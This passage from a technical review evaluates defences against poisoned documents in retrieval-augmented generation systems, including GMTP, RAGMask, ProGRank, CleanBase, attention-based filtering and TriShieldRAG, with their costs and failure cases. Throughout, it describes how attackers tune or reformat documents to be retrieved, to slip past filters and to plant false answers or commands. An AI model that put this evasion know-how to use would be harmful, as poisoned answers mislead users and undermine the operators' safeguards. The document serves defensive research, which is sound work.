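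Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP against an attacker who knows about it. Yin and colleagues tested it against existing attacks without adapting them to GMTP, and the papers on Confundo and SilentRetrieval do not include GMTP among the defences they test. The high filtering rates therefore come from attacks that were not designed to evade GMTP.

Tests of other defences show that attackers can regain some of their success by tuning documents against the defence. Qian added a re-ranker to the search system, which lowered SilentRetrieval's top-10 hit rate from 84.6% to 73.2%. Tuning the documents against the same re-ranker raised the rate to 79.4%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The documents' average perplexity rose only from 32.4 to 34.8, but each one took 42 minutes to make instead of 15. When the system combined the re-ranker with keyword search, the attacker recovered only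 about a quarter of the loss.

The attacker may not need the defender's exact model either. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov used a small Llama model to tune their documents for readability, and the documents defeated a filter that used GPT-4o. If masked-token probabilities carry over between models in the same way, keeping the choice of MLM secret would give an operator little protection.

A test of GMTP against an informed attacker should measure both how many poisoned documents reach the language model and what share the filter removes. Keeping every word in the poisoned documents predictable might reduce their similarity to the query so much that the retriever returns few of them. The one-token test is a reason not to assume this, since the retriever returned far fewer documents but many more of them got past the filter.

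## Where can the check run, what does it cost, and what can supplement it?

An operator can score documents with a masked language model either when they enter the corpus or after a retriever fetches them for a query. Scoring at entry happens once per document and doesn't make users wait longer, but it takes much more computation per document because there is no query to narrow down which tokens matter.

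### Scanning documents at entry

Masking every token in turn takes one MLM pass per token, or 100 passes for a 100-token passage. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports embedding the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO in 151 minutes, using an encoder about the size of BERT. If a masked pass takes as long as embedding a passage once, scoring every token of 8.8 million 100-token passages would take 100 times as long, or ten and a half days on the same machine. NQ would take about three days. That is feasible as a one-off job, but a 200-token passage needs twice as many passes, each over twice as much text, so it takes about four times as long.

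The simplest way to use fewer passes is to run the MLM once with nothing masked, but then the input includes each token the model is supposed to predict, so even a stray "sweaters" may get a high probability. Salazar and colleagues' one-pass estimate of the pseudo-log-likelihood gives only a total for the text. ELECTRA, the model behind RTD-Guard, scores each token separately, so it seems more suitable. Neither paper tested its method on a poisoned corpus. An operator could also mask every tenth token at once and cover the text in ten passes, though this would hide some of the context.

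Scanning a whole corpus would also raise many false alarms, especially on long documents. But an operator can hold a new document for review without keeping a user waiting. The operator must rescan a document whenever somebody edits it.

### Checking after retrieval

GMTP masks at most ten tokens in each of the ten retrieved documents, so it needs up to 100 MLM passes per query, plus one gradient computation per document. Scoring every token in NQ would take about as many passes as running GMTP on 2.7 million queries. A busy search service could reach that number quickly, but a small company's internal system might never reach it.

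GMTP repeats its work each time the retriever fetches a popular document. Much of this repetition seems avoidable. If GMTP restores each token before masking the next, a token's masked probability is the same for every query, and only the choice of tokens depends on the query. An operator could therefore compute and store every token's masked probability when a document enters the corpus, then use the gradient at query time only to choose which ones to average. A 100-token passage would need 100 stored numbers, compared with the 768 in its DPR vector. Kim and colleagues do not describe this version, but it should produce the same P-scores.

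### Two very different latency reports

Kim and colleagues report that GMTP's average latency was about 20% lower than the perplexity filter's and nearly 80% lower than that of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, which use the language model more. The averages are from five runs on two A6000 graphics processors.

It is surprising that the perplexity filter was slower, because GPT-2 gives the probability of every token in a single pass, so the filter should need only ten passes for ten documents. The paper shows the latencies in a chart without breaking them down, so the reason is unclear. Perplexity also depends only on the text, so an operator could compute it once, when a document enters the corpus, instead of at query time.

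Yin and colleagues measured these latencies, in seconds per query:

| Dataset | GRADA | ProGRank | GMTP | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.91 | 4.68 | 14.71 | 110.17 |
| NQ | 1.14 | 4.92 | 17.82 | 148.74 |
| MS MARCO | 0.63 | 4.58 | 11.25 | 95.61 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 4.73 | 14.60 | 118.17 |

The two reports don't directly contradict each other, because GMTP is the only defence that appears in both. The setups also differ, since Kim and colleagues checked ten documents per query, while Yin and colleagues' pools held about 55, including the poisoned ones. If Yin and colleagues' code ran GMTP on a whole pool, it needed up to 550 MLM passes per query instead of 100. They also do not state their hardware.

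Even 550 passes should not take 14 seconds on a modern graphics processor. The latencies include retrieving documents and generating an answer, but those steps can't account for much of the time, since GRADA took only 0.90 seconds in total. ProGRank computes 20 gradients per passage, or 1,100 if it probes a whole pool of 55, and still took a third as long as GMTP. I suspect the GMTP code ran its passes one at a time. At 25 milliseconds each, 550 passes would take about 14 seconds, and running them in batches would be much faster. Yin and colleagues do not explain the result, so it is worth timing GMTP on your own system before adopting it.

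### Masking text and measuring similarity

RAGMask, from Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, also masks parts of retrieved documents, but it measures the change in similarity to the query. It first retrieves more documents than the system needs. It then divides each one into stretches of m tokens, masks one stretch at a time, and embeds the document again. A stretch stays masked for good if

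sim(q, d) − sim(q, d with the stretch masked) ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Finally, RAGMask ranks the documents again by the similarity of what remains. With m = 10, a 100-token document takes ten encoder passes. The method needs no gradients, so it could work with a rented retriever that returns only vectors.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGMask on NQ and on FiQA, a set of finance questions. For each query, they picked three random documents from the corpus and added text to make the retriever return them. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of these documents appeared in the results. RAGMask lowered the success rate to 9% or less in all 32 combinations of attack, retriever and dataset.

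The attacks included two that an MLM would probably miss. One copies the query into the document, and RAGMask lowered its success rate on NQ with Contriever from 78% to 4%. The other, AdvRAGgen, trains a language model to rewrite the document so that it resembles the query without copying it. Its success rate fell from 91% to 8%. The rewritten documents had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 74, compared with 143 for the originals, so a perplexity filter would tend to remove the originals first.

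RAGMask also harms legitimate retrieval, because relevant documents owe their similarity to the words that match the query. The share of queries with at least one relevant document in the results fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the retriever and dataset. Those figures are for m = 1, while the attack results are for m = 10. A separate test on FiQA with AdvRAGgen used m = 10 for both:

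| δ | Queries with a relevant document retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

In the last row, the attack should succeed nearly as often as it does without a defence, because masking ten tokens should almost never lower the similarity by 0.5. But the success rate at this threshold was 57% for every mask length, which suggests that the rate without a defence in this test was 57%, not 95%. Even so, RAGMask would have prevented most of the successful attacks at δ = 0.01.

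RAGMask's weak point is a false document that is already on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. Its subject makes it similar to a query about the mountain's location, and masking "Mount Everest" would reduce a correct document's similarity just as much. The researchers drew their test documents from the corpus at random, so most were on other subjects and depended entirely on the added text to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG's false passages are about the target question, so RAGMask may do worse against them.

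The same paper presents RAGPart, which does most of its computation before any query arrives. It splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the vectors in different combinations, so that a run of injected tokens in one fragment has less effect. With five fragments and combinations of three, the success rate of HotFlip on NQ with Contriever fell from 87% to 0%. But the share of queries with a relevant document fell from 78% to 54%, a larger loss than with RAGMask.

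Masking tokens at random is much less useful. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that it barely affected the retrieval of malicious documents, because a few of the tuned tokens are often enough to keep a document in the results. They did not score how predictable the masked tokens were, so this is not evidence against GMTP, but it does show the value of choosing the tokens carefully. If a 100-token document has ten injected tokens, a random sample of ten will contain only one on average.

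### Unstable gradients

ProGRank, the defence by Yin and colleagues, tests whether a document's similarity to the query depends on a few fragile features. It scores each query-document pair 20 times, each time randomly ignoring about 10% of the document's tokens and switching off some of the encoder's internal units. It then computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to a small set of the encoder's parameters, whereas GMTP computes it with respect to the tokens' embeddings.

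If the similarity depends on many words, losing a few should hardly change the gradient. If it depends on a handful of injected tokens, the gradient may change a lot whenever some of them are missing. ProGRank measures the agreement between the R gradients g₁, …, g_R as

Rep = ‖(1/R) Σ g_r‖ / √((1/R) Σ ‖g_r‖²)

omitting a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two identical gradients give 1. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the average (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71, so they give 0.71. ProGRank subtracts −log(Rep) from the document's similarity score, along with a second penalty for runs that deviate strongly from the average. Both penalties count more for documents near the top of the ranking.

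ProGRank doesn't depend on how natural the words are, so it could catch a fluent document whose ranking depends on a few well-chosen words. Yin and colleagues haven't shown this, because all three of their attacks used tuned tokens. They also tested attacks designed to evade ProGRank, and a language model judged that between 1.6% and 3.4% of these succeeded, depending on the dataset. But the paper gives few details of how those attacks worked.

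Yin and colleagues do not assume that all poisoned documents are unstable. A false article that matches the query through many ordinary words should have fairly steady gradients and keep its rank. A legitimate document that matches mainly through one rare name may have unstable gradients and drop in rank.

### Near-identical documents

Many attacks add several documents for the same question, and these tend to resemble one another. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to scan a corpus before anyone queries it. It embeds every document, links each one to its ten nearest neighbours, and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then flags any group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

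CleanBase and an MLM seem to have opposite strengths. Averaged over six datasets, CleanBase missed 34.2% of the documents from white-box PoisonedRAG, which tunes tokens, but 5.7% of those from the black-box version, which does not. On NQ, it missed 72.6% and 9.6%, respectively. Jin and colleagues say this is because the white-box attack tunes each document separately, which makes the documents less alike. GMTP caught nearly all of the white-box documents in Kim and colleagues' main tests, but they did not test the black-box version.

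Two detectors that examine each document on its own did much worse. PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of legitimate documents on average, and DataSentinel missed more than 97% of the documents from both versions of PoisonedRAG.

CleanBase's false-positive rate was about 1.9% on average and 1.8% on NQ, where it flagged about 48,000 legitimate documents. Jin and colleagues found that removing these documents had little effect on answers, because other documents contained the same information. A corpus of near-identical contracts or product pages might produce many more false alarms, and losing a contract matters even when many others are similar.

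An attacker can evade CleanBase by adding fewer documents or making them less alike, although Jin and colleagues found that this also lowers the attack's success rate. CleanBase only flags groups of at least three documents, so it can't flag a lone poisoned document, such as the one SilentRetrieval uses for each question. If an attacker added documents over several weeks, CleanBase would have nothing to flag until the third arrived.

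### A passage's influence on the answer

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) look for poisoned passages at the last stage, when the language model writes its answer. The model's attention weights determine how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. The researchers add up the weights from the answer's tokens to each passage's tokens and convert the totals to percentages. Some versions count only the five or ten tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, so that long passages don't score higher just for being long.

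If ten passages contribute equally, each has a score of 10%. If one poisoned passage has 28% and the other nine have 8% each, the variance of the scores is 36. This is above the paper's threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the highest-scoring passage. It then repeats the test until the variance is low enough or it has removed the maximum share of passages the operator expects to be poisoned.

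The filter can catch false passages written in normal English, because a passage has to influence the answer for the attack to work. In most tests, one passage in ten was poisoned. When the attacker used false text written by a language model, the attack success rate for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice news questions fell from 30% to 8–10%. When the passage contained a command, the rate for Llama 2 on open-ended news questions fell from 88% to 5% or less. The filter was less reliable with a small DeepSeek model, where the success rate of commands on NQ fell only from 33% to 19–29%. Without an attack, the filter reduced accuracy by 4% to 6% on average.

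The method depends on poisoned passages being a minority. If five poisoned passages have 14% each and five legitimate ones have 6% each, the variance is only 16, and the filter keeps all ten. This seriously limits the method against PoisonedRAG, which can fill half of the top ten. The filter can also remove a legitimate passage if it is the only one with the correct answer, because the language model should draw on it heavily.

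Attacks designed to spread attention more evenly succeeded up to 35% of the time. They required full access to the model and the legitimate passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds per question, so Choudhary and colleagues tested only 20 questions per dataset. The operator also needs access to attention weights. These are not available for GPT-4o, so the researchers used Mistral-7B as a substitute.

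### Layers that share a blind spot

Combining defences helps only if they fail on different documents. TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, has three layers, none of which uses an MLM. The first screens documents as they enter the corpus, the second ranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies. TriShieldRAG lowered the attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ from 79% to 1%.

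Nearly all of that improvement came from one first-layer test, which checked whether a document contained the target question word for word. When Mohanty and colleagues changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents, all 500 passed the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time on NQ, compared with 56% without a defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

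The later layers failed together because both relied on the retrieved documents as a group. To study this, Mohanty and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved documents were poisoned:

| Poisoned documents out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

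The models agreed most when every document was poisoned because they all received the same false text, even though they had different makers and training data. When they disagreed, the system dropped the document it ranked lowest for trust and tried again. With no poisoned documents present, this step removed a legitimate document for 11 of the 100 questions. Mohanty and colleagues also attribute the higher success rate on NQ to this step, since the trust ranking can place poisoned documents above legitimate ones.

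An MLM check and CleanBase are a more promising pair because they use different evidence. Two filters that miss 10% and 20% of poisoned documents will together miss 2% if their misses are independent, but 10% if every document that gets past the first also gets past the second. Multiplying the rates would be especially misleading for fluent text. Even if GMTP missed every black-box PoisonedRAG document, CleanBase would still catch about 94% of them, and GMTP would catch most of the white-box documents that CleanBase misses. A single fluent document on the right subject could get past both, and in that case attention-based filtering would be the better addition.

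Each extra filter also removes legitimate text. If GMTP wrongly removes 5% of legitimate documents and CleanBase independently removes 1.9%, together they remove almost 7%. An operator can reduce this loss by removing a document only when both filters flag it, but this loses most of the extra coverage, since each filter is meant to catch what the other misses.
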